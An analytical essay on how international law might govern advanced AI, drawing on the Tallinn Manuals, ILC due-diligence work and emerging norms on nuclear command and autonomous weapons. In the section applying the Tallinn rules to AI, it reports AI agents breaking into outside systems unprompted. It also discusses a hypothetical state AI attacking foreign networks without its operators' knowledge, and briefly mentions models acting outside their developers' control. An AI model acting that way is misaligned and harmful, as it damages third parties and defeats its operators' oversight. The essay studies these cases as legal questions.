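All of these criticisms would apply to AI, some with more force. Drafters would often be tempted not to mention that their rules were new. Governments also know where their interests lie, because the United States and China have most of the leading developers, while most other countries would mainly be users or potential victims. A definition based on computing power, for instance, could be written to cover a rival's companies but not one's own. Seats for every region would help, but they would not give a country without AI developers the knowledge to spot such a clause.

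The shortage of suitable experts may be the hardest problem. The ILC's Statute requires members with recognised competence in international law, and few such people understand how companies train and test the most capable models. Many of the people who do understand it work for those companies. Others work for governments that want their own industry to succeed, or at universities that depend on companies for money or access to models. A drafting body could exclude everyone with a conflict of interest, but few of the remaining candidates would have first-hand knowledge of the systems.

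Lawyers could instead write the rules and call in technical advisers, as the ILC has done. In 1953 its special rapporteur on the law of the sea consulted a small group of experts on how to draw boundaries at sea. They recommended the equidistance rule that the ILC later put into its draft on the seabed. The ICJ observed in its 1969 judgment that the experts had been thinking of practical convenience and map-making, not legal theory. Advisers can therefore decide the substance of a rule even when lawyers draft it.

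The same could easily happen with AI, where the answer to a technical-sounding question often benefits some parties at the expense of others. If drafters asked which tests reliably detect a dangerous ability, an adviser from a large company might sincerely recommend the tests the company already runs. Smaller competitors would then have to buy or build them. An adviser from a government laboratory might prefer a definition that happens to leave out military systems.

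A drafting body could reduce this risk by making advisers declare their employers, funding and shares, and by publishing their advice so that competitors and independent researchers can challenge it. It could also ask advisers from rival companies and rival countries the same question separately, since their interests should differ. If they agreed, the answer would be more credible, except on matters where the whole industry has a common interest, such as who pays for harm. Former employees could also advise, but some still hold shares in the company they left. Those who have sold them have fewer conflicts, though after a few years of drafting they may no longer know how the newest models work.

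## What happened when experts restated the law on cyber operations?

The restatement of the law on cyber operations is the closest precedent for expert drafting on AI. When lawyers first tried to write down the law on hacking between states, the technology was new, governments operated in secret, and few had said which rules they thought applied. Independent experts still produced the Tallinn Manual in 2013 and a much longer second edition in 2017. Governments have had nine years to respond to the second edition.

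### How the experts wrote the Tallinn Manuals

The project followed a major cyberattack on Estonia in 2007. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research centre in the Estonian capital, brought the experts together, and Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College led them. The first group spent three years on its manual, according to the GW Law Library. The manual focused on the most severe operations, those that count as force between states or happen during a war. The second edition added the more common incidents that fall short of force. CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* page credits nineteen experts with the second edition and stresses that the edition represents only their views, not those of NATO or any state.

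Jensen (2018), who belonged to both groups of experts, describes their work in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*. After critics objected that the first group was too Western, the organisers added members from Belarus, China, Japan and Thailand. Every expert had to agree to a rule before it went into the manual. In a commentary below each rule, the experts explained the rule and recorded their remaining disagreements.

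The experts used a rough code to show how many of them held each view. "The majority" meant most of them. "Some of the Experts" usually meant several people or a small minority, and "a few" meant one person or sometimes two. If the experts "acknowledged a view", none of them held it, but they knew that other people did. So a reader can learn, for example, that most of the experts thought a spy who hacks while inside another country violates that country's sovereignty, and that some did not. ILC articles rarely show this much about how far their drafters agreed.

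Governments had one chance to comment, at several meetings the Dutch government arranged on the draft of the second manual. More than fifty states took part, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The experts considered the comments but did not have to accept any of them.

The experts said that they were only restating existing law as of a particular date. Boer emphasises in *Lex Lata Comes with a Date* that the first manual described the law as of June 2012. The second describes it as of June 2016. Such a restatement starts to go out of date as soon as governments say or do something new.

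That is the main reason for a third edition. In the University of Reading's announcement of the project, Schmitt explained that states were now taking positions on how international law governs cyber activities. The CCDCOE invited experts around the world to suggest changes in 2021. Two lawyers contributed material on the peaceful settlement of disputes in 2025, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025). In August 2026, Just Security's *Marko Milanovic*, a profile of one of the project's general editors, still described the project as "ongoing". It has already taken about as long as a quick ILC topic, even without the ILC's procedures.

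### Is sovereignty a rule that a state can break?

Rule 4 of the second manual forbids states from conducting cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. An agent breaks this rule by entering a country and using a USB stick to put malware on a computer there. More generally, the experts gave two grounds for finding a violation: infringement of the other state's territorial integrity, and interference with functions that belong to its government, such as holding elections.

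Everyone accepts that states are sovereign, but they disagree over whether sovereignty is itself a rule or only the principle behind other rules, such as the bans on using force and on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. Gary Corn, then the senior legal adviser at US Cyber Command, argued in February 2017 that it could be only a principle. The difference matters because much hacking is neither forceful nor coercive. A foreign agency that quietly disabled a city's tax computers for a week would probably break Rule 4, but if sovereignty is only a principle, the agency might not have broken international law at all.

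Jensen preferred a third view, that sovereignty works differently in different settings. States treat it one way on land and another at sea or in space, and they have never treated espionage as a violation in itself. He had joined the consensus on Rule 4, so the experts probably agreed on its wording but disagreed somewhat about what it meant.

Governments then divided over the rule. The United Kingdom rejected it in May 2018, when its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said he was not persuaded that the law contained any specific prohibition beyond the ban on intervention. Another attorney general repeated this position in 2022. The Netherlands accepted the rule in 2019 and generally endorsed the manual's wording of Rule 4. France took a broader view the same year, treating any state's cyberattack on French systems as a breach of sovereignty. The African Union later adopted a common position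 that a state acts unlawfully if it enters computer systems in another state without permission, even if it does no damage.

The experts' rule therefore has fairly broad support among governments that have taken a clear position, although they disagree about how serious an intrusion must be to violate it. But in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty*, a 2026 post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, the legal scholar Tsvetelina van Benthem still called the debate over the rule "lingering" and assumed that the rule existed so that she could discuss how it applies to AI.

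### When does hacking count as an attack?

A second dispute is over which cyber operations count as "attacks" under the law of war. The law's main protections for civilians, such as the duty not to target them, apply to attacks, which a 1977 treaty defines as acts of violence against the adversary. The treaty's drafters were thinking of bombs and bullets. The law professor Rain Liivoja sets out the main views in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026).

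| A cyber operation is an attack if it | Who has supported this view |
|---|---|
| injures people or physically damages objects | All the Tallinn experts, in Rule 92 |
| forces someone to replace physical parts | Most of the Tallinn experts, and recently Ukraine |
| disables a system without physical damage | A minority of the Tallinn experts |
| destroys or corrupts data, even if the system still works | Several states, more recently |

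Slides by Schmitt (2024) show that governments disagree about whether data are an "object" that the law protects from attack. The answer would decide, for instance, whether an army may wipe a civilian pension database during a war. Denmark holds that data are not in general an object, while Costa Rica holds that civilian data are protected in the same way as other civilian objects. France also counts data as an object, and Germany includes harmful effects on stored information in its definition of an attack.

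In Liivoja's view, the words "attack" and "object" became contestable because technology made data far more valuable than anyone could have foreseen in 1977, not because the drafting was careless. The treaty's wording was neutral about technology, which often helps a text last. The treaty therefore still applied to cyber operations, but it left unclear what armies could do to a database.

### Did states follow the manuals?

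Efrony and Shany (2018), in *A Rule Book on the Shelf?*, studied eleven cyber operations that took place after the first manual was published, and compared states' behavior with the Tallinn rules. They concluded that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the rules, and that states differed in how much they wanted legal certainty. Governments tended to treat international law as optional in this field. They combined legal and non-legal responses, and enforced the rules to varying degrees. But Efrony and Shany thought that states might become more willing to accept the rules as they came to need coordinated responses to cyberattacks.

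These findings need some caution because researchers can only study operations that have become public, and silence about those operations is hard to interpret. A victim that makes no legal complaint may reject the rule, but it may also lack proof of who was responsible or want to keep the same methods available for itself. The second manual was also less than two years old, so governments had little time to absorb its new peacetime rules.

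Governments have said much more since then. In February 2025 the chair of UN talks on the subject counted 32 published national positions, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025). CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* (2025) reports that Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea set out their views that summer. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) puts the total at 37 by October 2026. That is still fewer than one in five UN members, but the African Union and the European Union, which together have more than 80 member countries, have also adopted common positions.

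The manuals were partly why states took positions on the rules. Ingber argues in *Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace* that the Tallinn process drove states to consider the rules and keep developing them. The Dutch endorsement of Rule 4 is an example, and even the British rejection addressed a question that the experts had put in writing. The UN talks also prompted states to take positions. UNIDIR's *Further building common understandings on international law and cyberspace* describes Thailand's position as a response to calls in UN progress reports for states to share their views.

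### What governments could agree on at the UN

While the independent experts worked on the manuals, the UN was running its own groups of governmental experts. These experts represented their governments, and each report needed everyone's consent. The first group, set up in 2004, failed to agree on a report. A later group's 2013 report affirmed that international law, and especially the UN Charter, applies to cyberspace. *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, by Hurel, recounts that the 2015 report repeated this and proposed eleven non-binding norms for how states should behave.

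In June 2017 the fifth group broke down over a single draft paragraph on countermeasures, self-defence and the law of war. Cuba and Russia published statements rejecting it, and China reportedly objected as well. Cuba feared that the text would turn cyberspace into a theatre of war and justify unilateral force. Cuba and Russia still said that international law applied, but they objected to naming the particular rules that might allow a stronger state to retaliate.

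The second Tallinn Manual, published a few months earlier, had rules on all three subjects. The experts who drafted it could agree partly because their agreement did not commit any government to anything, so their success was weak evidence that states would agree too.

The General Assembly responded to the breakdown by setting up a new group of governmental experts and a working group open to every state. Both adopted reports by consensus in 2021. A second open working group then met until July 2025 under Burhan Gafoor of Singapore. UNIDIR's *Unpacking the UN OEWG on ICT in the Context of International Security* (2026) describes its conclusion as a success.

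Its members agreed on a good deal, but not on whether to write new law. In the February 2025 session that Digital Watch recorded, Cuba, China, Pakistan and Russia wanted new binding rules for cyberspace, while Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom thought existing law was enough. Sweden warned that negotiations could reopen rules that states had already accepted. Opponents of a treaty on state responsibility give a similar warning. Thailand replied, in effect, that states need a shared understanding of existing law before they can write any new law.

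In July 2025 the group agreed to hand over to a permanent UN body in 2026. Thailand and Switzerland had wanted the new body to include a forum devoted to international law, but governments did not create a separate group for the subject. No treaty is in prospect. Liivoja reports that speakers at a 2026 conference in Tallinn considered broader treaty reform of the law of war unrealistic for now, which leaves the law to develop through military guidance, national legislation and published positions.

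### Would the ILC have done better?

After the breakdown of 2017, Delerue argued in *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* (2018) that governments should keep the political talks but refer the legal questions to the ILC. Governments would have their usual say over the drafts, and the ILC could also consult companies such as Microsoft, which had proposed its own treaty.

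The Assembly has not taken up the idea, so one can only compare Delerue's arguments with what happened in other forums. He expected governments' comments to the ILC to show which rules they accepted as law. Many have now published that information without the ILC. He also thought the ILC would be more representative than the expert groups, in which only 38 states had ever taken part. This was a fair criticism in 2018, but the open working groups have since given every state a seat. Delerue doubted that so many participants could agree, but they have done so twice, although mostly on fairly general points.

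His least convincing claim is that the ILC would only codify existing law and would therefore not alarm governments. To write an article on sovereignty in cyberspace, the ILC would have had to decide whether the British or the Dutch were right.

Delerue argued that the ILC's slowness, which most people treat as a defect, could be an advantage. He accepted that the work could take years or even decades. But governments had only just begun to use international law to respond to cyber incidents. He dated the first real use to the American response to the hacking of Sony Pictures, which the United States blamed on North Korea. A slow process would let states develop their practice while the drafters worked, and lawyers could use the early drafts before the work was finished.

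If the ILC had started in 2019 and taken eight years, as it did over general principles of law, it would be finishing in 2027 with at least 37 national positions to draw on. Very few were available when the 2017 manual was written, so Delerue was right on this point. The extra years have been less help with the disputed questions. During that time, some states have supported a view of the meaning of "attack" that goes beyond even that of the minority of the Tallinn experts. A drafter today would therefore have better evidence of the disagreement but would not find it easier to choose between the views.

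Most of the new material also consists of government statements about the law. Much of what governments do in other countries' networks remains secret, and secret conduct cannot help create custom. Liivoja considers the exact legal significance of published positions unsettled, but thinks they at least count as opinio juris.

Governments published their positions partly because UN reports asked for them and the manuals offered a precise text to accept or reject. A body working on AI might therefore get useful state practice sooner by publishing an early draft and asking governments to respond article by article than by waiting for practice to build up.

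### What carries over to AI

Lawyers have already begun to apply the Tallinn rules to AI. In 2026, AI agents broke into several outside computer systems without being told to. In July, OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face, a company that makes tools for AI developers, and in September the public learned that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website. In EJIL: Talk!, Van Benthem considers a possible next case, in which a state uses an AI model to defend its networks and the model attacks systems in another country without its operators' knowledge. Whether the state has violated the other country's sovereignty may depend on whether the sovereignty rule requires intent.

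A group like the Tallinn experts could usefully work on that question, because they would have an older rule to interpret. But the rule would not cover most of the incidents so far, because Rule 4 applies to states and to others whose conduct counts as a state's, and these agents belonged to companies.

Many proposed norms for advanced AI are even further from existing law. The Tallinn experts could nearly always start with a familiar rule, on force, embassies or the sea, and ask how it applied to a computer network. No equivalent rule requires a state to have AI models tested before release, to let outside evaluators into a laboratory, or to halt a dangerous training run. The Tallinn experts excluded "progressive development" of the law from their task, and an AI manual with the same limit would omit most of what people want from AI rules.

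The evidence may be easier to find for AI than it was for cyber operations. Governments hide their hacking, but they have to publish their AI laws, and domestic companies usually complain publicly about the ones they dislike. But governments know what their own hackers do, while a few companies hold much of the important information about advanced AI. Experts drafting AI rules would need access to those companies as well as comments from governments, and the Tallinn meetings offer no model for getting that access.

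An expert group on AI could easily adopt the Tallinn method of recording disagreement. If most members thought that existing law required states to warn each other about dangerous incidents, and two thought it did not, the group could record both views in the commentary. It could also give the date on which it last checked the law. For AI, it might need to check more often than every four years, the gap between the first two manuals.

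## Do existing duties to prevent harm abroad already reach advanced AI?

International law already covers some of the harm that advanced AI could do abroad. Every state must take reasonable care, known as due diligence, that people on its territory do not seriously harm other states, and this duty has no exception for software. It is much less clear how far a government must regulate an AI developer before any harm has occurred. In 2001 the International Law Commission (ILC) wrote detailed articles on such precautions, but it mainly had things like factories and dams in mind, and several parts of the text fit AI badly.

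### From warships to greenhouse gases

One of the first disputes over due diligence concerned a private company's product. In 1862 an English shipyard built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy during the American Civil War, and the British government failed to stop it from sailing. The crew took on guns elsewhere and destroyed dozens of Union merchant ships. Britain and the United States later agreed on rules for an arbitration, and in 1872 the tribunal found that Britain had not shown the due diligence it owed as a neutral state. It ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold. *Due Diligence in International Law* (Ridings, 2025), a talk to European government lawyers, places the case near the start of the duty's history.

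A private company also caused the harm in the Trail Smelter case. Sulphur dioxide from its smelter in western Canada crossed the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941 a tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury in another state. The tribunal held Canada responsible and set rules for running the smelter in future.

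The ICJ put the duty in more general terms in 1949, after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel and more than forty sailors died. Without finding that Albania had laid the mines, the court held that it must have known about them and should have warned the ships, because no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) draws two conditions from the judgment: the state must know of the potential harm, and it must have a real chance of preventing or reducing that harm by acting reasonably. The ICJ also said that a state does not necessarily know about a danger just because the source is on its territory.

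The ICJ's 2025 climate opinion was more demanding about what governments must do in advance. It interpreted the customary duty to prevent significant harm to other states' environments. In Ridings's summary, a state has to adopt suitable rules and enforce them with some vigilance. The standard depends on the state's capabilities, scientific and technological information, and relevant international rules and standards, but a court judges it objectively. A state can also be responsible for failing to regulate the emissions of private companies.

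If the same reasoning applies to AI, a government could not excuse itself by pointing out that a private company built the model. But the opinion was about the environment, and Ridings lists several questions the ICJ left open. The court called the standard "stringent" without explaining what that requires beyond an ordinary standard. It also did not say whether due diligence is a general principle of law or an obligation in its own right.

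### The 2001 articles and a power grid

The ILC's nineteen articles on preventing transboundary harm are the fullest statement of what a careful government should do. They are not a treaty, although the ILC recommended one. The ICJ has since recognized parts of this procedure as binding on states generally, at least for environmental harm. In 2010 it held that a state must assess an industrial project that may cause significant harm across a border. In 2015 it held that the state must also notify and consult the other state if the assessment confirms the risk.

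Suppose a company in state A plans to train a general-purpose model that could help someone attack the power grid in state B. Article 1 limits the articles to lawful activities that risk significant harm to another state "through their physical consequences". Training a model is lawful and a blackout would be significant harm, but it is harder to show that the blackout would be a physical consequence of the training.

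The ILC explained in its commentary that it added this test to exclude harm from monetary policy and similar decisions. The harm must result from a physical quality of the activity itself. A weapons store can qualify because explosives may blow up by accident, but not merely because someone might later use the weapons in a war.

On that reasoning, the articles would not cover a model that helps a criminal attack B's grid, because the harm comes from someone's later choice to misuse it. If the model attacked the grid by itself while pursuing another task, the case would be closer to an accidental explosion, but software still lacks the physical quality that the commentary requires. B could reply that a blackout causes physical harm by stopping water pumps and hospital equipment, and that the ILC only wanted to exclude economic policy. A judge might accept this, but B would be unwise to rest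 its whole case on the articles.

Article 2 covers both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm, so applying it requires an estimate of probability. A two-hour blackout in one town would be an example of significant harm, and a national blackout lasting weeks in winter would be an example of disastrous harm. An engineer can estimate the chance that a dam will fail from the record of other dams. The chance that the model will cause a blackout depends on who gets access, which tools they connect to it and how well B defends its grid, and no comparable record exists.

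The ILC did not require a number, however. Under its commentary, foreseeability depends on what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known about the possible harm. That helps B, because government testers have watched AI models break into simulated company networks, although those networks had no active defenders. If the company's own tests showed a similar ability, A could hardly call the risk unforeseeable.

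### What state A would owe if the articles applied

Article 3, which contains the main duty, would require A to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm or at least minimise the risk. This is an obligation of conduct, so if an attack succeeded, A would be in breach only if it had failed to make the effort that a careful government would have made. Article 5 adds that A must pass the necessary laws and set up suitable monitoring.

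Under article 6, the company would need A's permission before it started, and again before any major change. For an AI model, a major change might include further training on hacking or a connection to the internet. The article also covers activities that began before the permit system did, so A would have to bring existing models under that system. But "the activity" could mean training the model, releasing it or running it, and the ILC had no reason to separate these. Unlike a factory's owner, who usually knows what the factory will make, a developer may not know what a model can do until after training, so A would probably have to give permission in stages.

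Article 7 requires A to base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. If the assessment finds a risk of significant harm, article 8 requires A to notify the states likely to be affected and send them the technical information behind the finding. A must then wait up to six months for their replies before deciding.

This works for a dam on a shared river, where A would notify one or two neighbours. A model that could help attack B's grid could probably help attack most other grids too, so A might have to notify nearly every country. Some of them would be rivals, and they might learn how to carry out the attack from a thorough assessment. Article 14 lets A withhold information that is vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets, as long as it cooperates in good faith and shares as much as it can. A could probably withhold most of what matters about an advanced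 model on one of these two grounds.

B could then ask for consultations under article 9. It would have no veto. If the two states failed to agree, A could still approve the model, but it would have to take B's interests into account. Article 10 lists what they should weigh in looking for a fair balance:

- how great the risk is, and whether anyone can prevent or repair the harm
- how important the activity is to A, compared with the potential harm to B
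- how far each state is willing to share the cost of prevention
- whether the company could do the work elsewhere or in another way, and whether it would remain viable with the precautions
- what standards B applies to similar activities of its own

The last factor could weaken B's case, because B could not easily insist that A do more if B let its own companies release equally capable models without a permit. The cost-sharing factor suggests a practical compromise in which A delays the release and gives B's grid operators early access to the model, and B pays the operators to find and fix weaknesses.

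A might never notify anyone, perhaps because it had not realised what the company was training. Article 11 lets B ask for notification if it has reasonable grounds to believe there is a risk, and B must document those grounds. If the states then consult, B can ask A to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period. B would have trouble documenting its grounds because a satellite photograph of a data centre, unlike one of a dam under construction, shows little about the model inside.

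Articles 16 and 17 fit AI better. A would need contingency plans for emergencies and would have to notify B of any emergency immediately, by the fastest means available. If thieves stole the model, or it began to act outside the company's control, B's grid operators would have at least some time to prepare. The duty to notify also doesn't require A and B to agree on how likely the danger is, because it has already appeared.

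### Copied weights and attacks under way

A trained model is a set of numbers called weights, which anyone who has them can copy. The 2001 articles assume that a dangerous activity stays where the government can supervise it and, if necessary, withdraw permission. Once the company publishes the weights or a thief takes them, A cannot stop people elsewhere from running the model. If someone in state C then used a copy to attack B, C would be the state with control over the attacker.

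A could still be responsible for failing to act earlier, for example by not requiring tests before publication or better protection against theft. The *Alabama* case supports this view, since Britain's failure was letting the ship leave, and the ship did its damage far from Britain. But the tribunal applied rules that Britain and the United States had agreed on for warships in a particular war. No court has held a state responsible for a general-purpose product that people later misused abroad.

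The articles also do not settle who pays for the harm if prevention fails. The ILC's separate 2006 principles recommend that the operator of a hazardous activity be liable without proof of fault.

If an attack on B is already under way from A's territory, the Corfu Channel rule gives B a better argument than the 2001 articles do. In 2015, UN governmental experts proposed a non-binding norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful acts with information technology. UNIDIR's *Due Diligence in Cyberspace* (2023) traces this norm to the due diligence principle. A later group of experts explained in 2021 that the norm applies only if the state is aware of the operation or has received notice of it in good faith. The state should then take the appropriate, available and feasible steps to stop the operation, but need not monitor everything on its networks.

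So B could tell A that a customer of the company was using the model against B's grid, and A could order the company to close the account. This would be fairly simple if the model ran on the company's own servers.

Lawyers disagree about whether a state must act before it is warned of harm. Observer Research Foundation's *The responsibility to inspect* describes a dispute in the Tallinn Manual over whether states must prevent harmful cyber operations or only react to them. It also distinguishes actual knowledge, such as a report from the victim, from constructive knowledge, which means what a state should have known. If states only have to react to what they actually know, due diligence would hardly apply to training or releasing a model.

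Okwori (2026), in *The Obligation Within the Obligation*, argues that the duty to prevent cyber harm across borders includes a duty to monitor. Governments are understandably wary of a duty that could justify watching all internet traffic. But for advanced AI, a state could meet a narrower duty by watching only the few companies and data centres able to train the most capable models.

The table gives a rough ranking of A's possible duties, from the best supported to the least.

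| What A might owe B | Main legal basis | How firm it is for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stop an attack that it knows about and can prevent | Corfu Channel | Fairly firm, though some governments doubt that it binds them in cyberspace |
| Assess the risk, then notify and consult | 2001 articles and later ICJ judgments | Firm for environmental harm, arguable for AI |
| Regulate AI developers in advance | 2025 climate opinion, by analogy | Plausible but untested |
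| Require a permit and wait up to six months for replies | 2001 articles | Weak, since the articles do not clearly cover software |

### Are states already obliged to regulate AI?

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that states already have a duty to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. They accept that nobody knows how likely this is. They cite a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers in which more than a third thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

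Druzin and colleagues rely mainly on the precautionary principle and the human right to life. The precautionary principle holds that governments should not delay preventive measures against serious and possibly irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain. Druzin and colleagues argue that this is a general principle of international law, and that it has grown beyond environmental law to cover any existential risk to humanity. The right to life requires governments to protect people as well as not to kill them. Druzin and colleagues conclude that the two together oblige states to regulate AI now. If this is correct, a legal framework for the risk already exists, and states would not need a treaty to create the basic duty.

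Some case law supports a duty to act on known dangers. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people living beside it. An expert report had warned the authorities of this risk two years earlier. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to act. A government that ignored clear warnings about a dangerous AI system in its own country could face a similar claim.

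Human rights treaties are harder to apply to harm abroad, because they mainly protect people within a state's jurisdiction. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a claim by six young Portuguese people against more than thirty other countries over their greenhouse gas emissions, because the applicants were not within those countries' jurisdiction. Other human rights bodies interpret jurisdiction more broadly. But China, one of the two states that matter most for advanced AI, has signed but never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty containing the right to life, so an argument against it would have to rely on customary international law.

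The status of the precautionary principle is also in doubt. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact contours. The ICJ has used precaution to help interpret other duties but has not held that it binds states by itself. A general principle of law also needs recognition, and according to *The International Law Commission's Seventy-Sixth (2025) Session*, most ILC members understood recognition to come mainly from the practice of states. There is little sign of such recognition for extinction risk. Druzin and colleagues note that neither the EU's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's AI convention directly addresses that risk. They offer this as a reason the duty matters, but it is also evidence that governments do not think they have such a duty.

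A government that accepted a duty of precaution would still have little guidance on how to fulfil it. Precaution could justify anything from compulsory testing to a ban on the largest training runs, and a government with a modest AI law could say it had already complied. A case based on due diligence would be narrower and probably easier to win, because a court would have to decide only whether a particular government had ignored a foreseeable danger to another country, not whether AI might end humanity.

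### The ILC's work on due diligence

The International Law Commission (ILC) is now considering some of these uncertainties. Ridings's first report is introductory. It covers material from the late nineteenth century to the present and discusses what form the final text might take, according to the ILC's *Due diligence in international law* (2026). In her 2025 talk, Ridings called the task a mapping exercise and compared the subject to a spider's web because many fields of law use due diligence in slightly different ways.

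The members debated the report in July 2026. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, Oyarzábal (2026) praised it but warned against using environmental law as a template for every other field. Environmental law is a tempting model because it has the most detailed practice, but some of its rules may not work elsewhere. He also noted that the International Law Association had to discontinue its own study group on due diligence because it could not find a workable way to compare the different fields.

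Oyarzábal also proposed distinguishing three ideas that courts and governments often confuse. The no-harm rule, that a state must not allow harmful activities under its control, would be the broad foundation. The prevention principle would be the version for environmental law, with its impact assessments and threshold of significant harm. Due diligence would be the standard for judging whether a state had done enough.

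The choice would affect A's duties in the power-grid example. Under Oyarzábal's scheme, the no-harm rule would reach an AI company in A, but A would not automatically have to carry out the assessments that environmental law requires. Several states took a wider view in the climate proceedings, arguing that due diligence extends beyond environmental harm and does not depend on a minimum level of damage. If the ILC agreed with them, it would have to explain how the new text related to its 2001 articles.

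Cyberspace is clearly part of the topic. Oyarzábal lists it among the fields that the report surveys, and during the 2026 session UNIDIR arranged a meeting between ILC members and cyber diplomats, to which Ridings contributed. AI does not appear in the ILC's summary of the report, Oyarzábal's statement or Ridings's 2025 talk.

Governments have so far said more about due diligence in cyberspace than about the ILC's new topic, which the General Assembly took note of in December 2025. The Netherlands considers due diligence binding in cyberspace, but the United Kingdom said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific rule. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in cyberspace* finds that states also disagree about what conduct the duty requires, how much a state must know, how serious the harm must be, and what a country owes when an attack merely passes through its networks.

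As governments finished the text of the last UN working group on cyber security, the EU, Switzerland and Canada were among those disappointed that it did not adequately reflect their discussions of due diligence and other subjects, according to Digital Watch. The EU also told the Sixth Committee in 2025 that a stringent standard was important for obligations connected with sea-level rise. These governments will probably want the ILC to write a fairly strong text. Governments that resisted a binding duty in cyberspace have the same reasons to resist one here.

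### Why a general text could reach AI first

The ILC took up due diligence in 2025. Its recent topics have taken six to eight years, and at that pace it will finish this one between 2031 and 2033. An AI topic proposed in 2028 would finish in about 2037. The ILC could adopt its first provisions on due diligence within a few years, and lawyers could start citing them then. The main risk to this timetable is that Ridings's term ends in 2027, and a change of rapporteur could slow the work.

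A general text also avoids some of the political obstacles. Members would not need to agree on a definition of advanced AI, and governments that oppose new AI rules would have less reason to see the project as aimed at them. The final text could affect AI without mentioning it. If the ILC concluded that due diligence applies outside environmental law, covers dangers a government ought to have known about, and includes a duty to regulate private companies, B's lawyers could cite all three conclusions against A.

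Due diligence could also give legal weight to non-binding norms. The ICJ has said that the care a state must take depends partly on relevant international rules and standards. If most states that host leading AI developers came to require certain safety tests, or adopted the newer AI-specific commitments, a state that required nothing similar would find it harder to show that it had been careful. The required care would then rise as standards improved, without amendments to the ILC's text.

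The same flexibility makes the text unlikely to specify which models need testing, how long a developer should wait before release, or when A must warn B. The ILC could still put an AI example in its commentaries, which would give judges and government lawyers something definite to cite. Ridings has stressed that she wants to hear from states about their practice, so a government that wants such an example could start by sending her its AI laws and the rules it applies to developers.

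## Which newer norms for advanced AI are settled enough to codify?

None of the main proposals for governing advanced AI is yet a rule of customary international law. The closest is the norm that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Experts could also restate how the existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons. The EU, China and California already have laws on assessing AI models and reporting incidents. Drafters could draw on these laws, but the result would be progressive development rather than codification.

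The table compares six candidate norms on four points. The first two, whether states act on the norm and whether they say the law requires it, are the two elements of custom. The other two, who objects and how precisely drafters could word the norm, affect whether a text is worth writing even if its authors admit it is new law.

| Candidate norm | Who acts on it | Do they say international law requires it? | Who objects or holds back | Could drafters state it precisely? |
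|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear launches | At least four nuclear-armed states, as declared policy | No | The United States and Russia voted against a UN text | Yes for the final order, less so for AI that advises |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Most states support limits, but major militaries are developing the weapons | Yes for the existing law of war, mostly no for new limits | Mainly Russia and the United States | Partly |
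| Assessing dangerous capabilities before release | The EU, China and California, for different risks | No | The US federal government prefers voluntary reviews | The procedure yes, the level of danger no |
| Reporting serious incidents | The EU, China and California, to their own authorities | No | No open opponent, but states may not want to warn rivals | Yes |
| Outside evaluation of developers | The EU in part, the United States by voluntary agreement | No | The US federal government | Partly |
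| Limits on AI that improves itself or escapes control | Hardly any state directly | No | Few states have taken a clear position | Not yet |

### Human control over nuclear launch decisions

After Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, the United Kingdom and France had made a similar joint commitment in 2022. In December 2024, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that humans must carry out a president's decision to use these weapons.

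So at least four of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed the norm. But the two leaders affirmed only a need for human control, and neither said that international law required it. In late 2025 more than a hundred states voted in the General Assembly for a resolution urging nuclear-armed states to declare that AI would not start a nuclear attack on its own. The United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, voted against it. A government can oppose a resolution and still accept the norm behind it, as the US statute suggests, but these votes make it harder to argue that the norm is already law.

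Secrecy is another problem. Governments don't publish how their launch systems work, and secret conduct can't help create customary law. Other states can see only the declarations, which are better evidence of what governments will promise than of what they do.

The wording is clear enough about the final order, which a machine may not give, but less clear about the steps before it. If an AI system reports with great confidence that missiles are on their way and a president has ten minutes to respond, the president still makes the decision, but bases it almost entirely on that report. The 2022 commitment covers this case better than the Lima statement does, because it also requires human involvement in actions critical to informing the decision.

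An expert body could write the narrow version in a single article. It should probably present it as a proposed treaty rule, because calling it customary law would encourage nuclear-armed states to deny that it binds them.

### Limits on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a convention on conventional weapons that 128 countries have ratified. In 2023 they told a group of governmental experts to draw up by consensus the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the group's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 countries with that view.

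On 5 September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Negotiators had not yet settled what to do about them. Before the next meeting, in November, Brazil and six other countries proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines that are not under human control.

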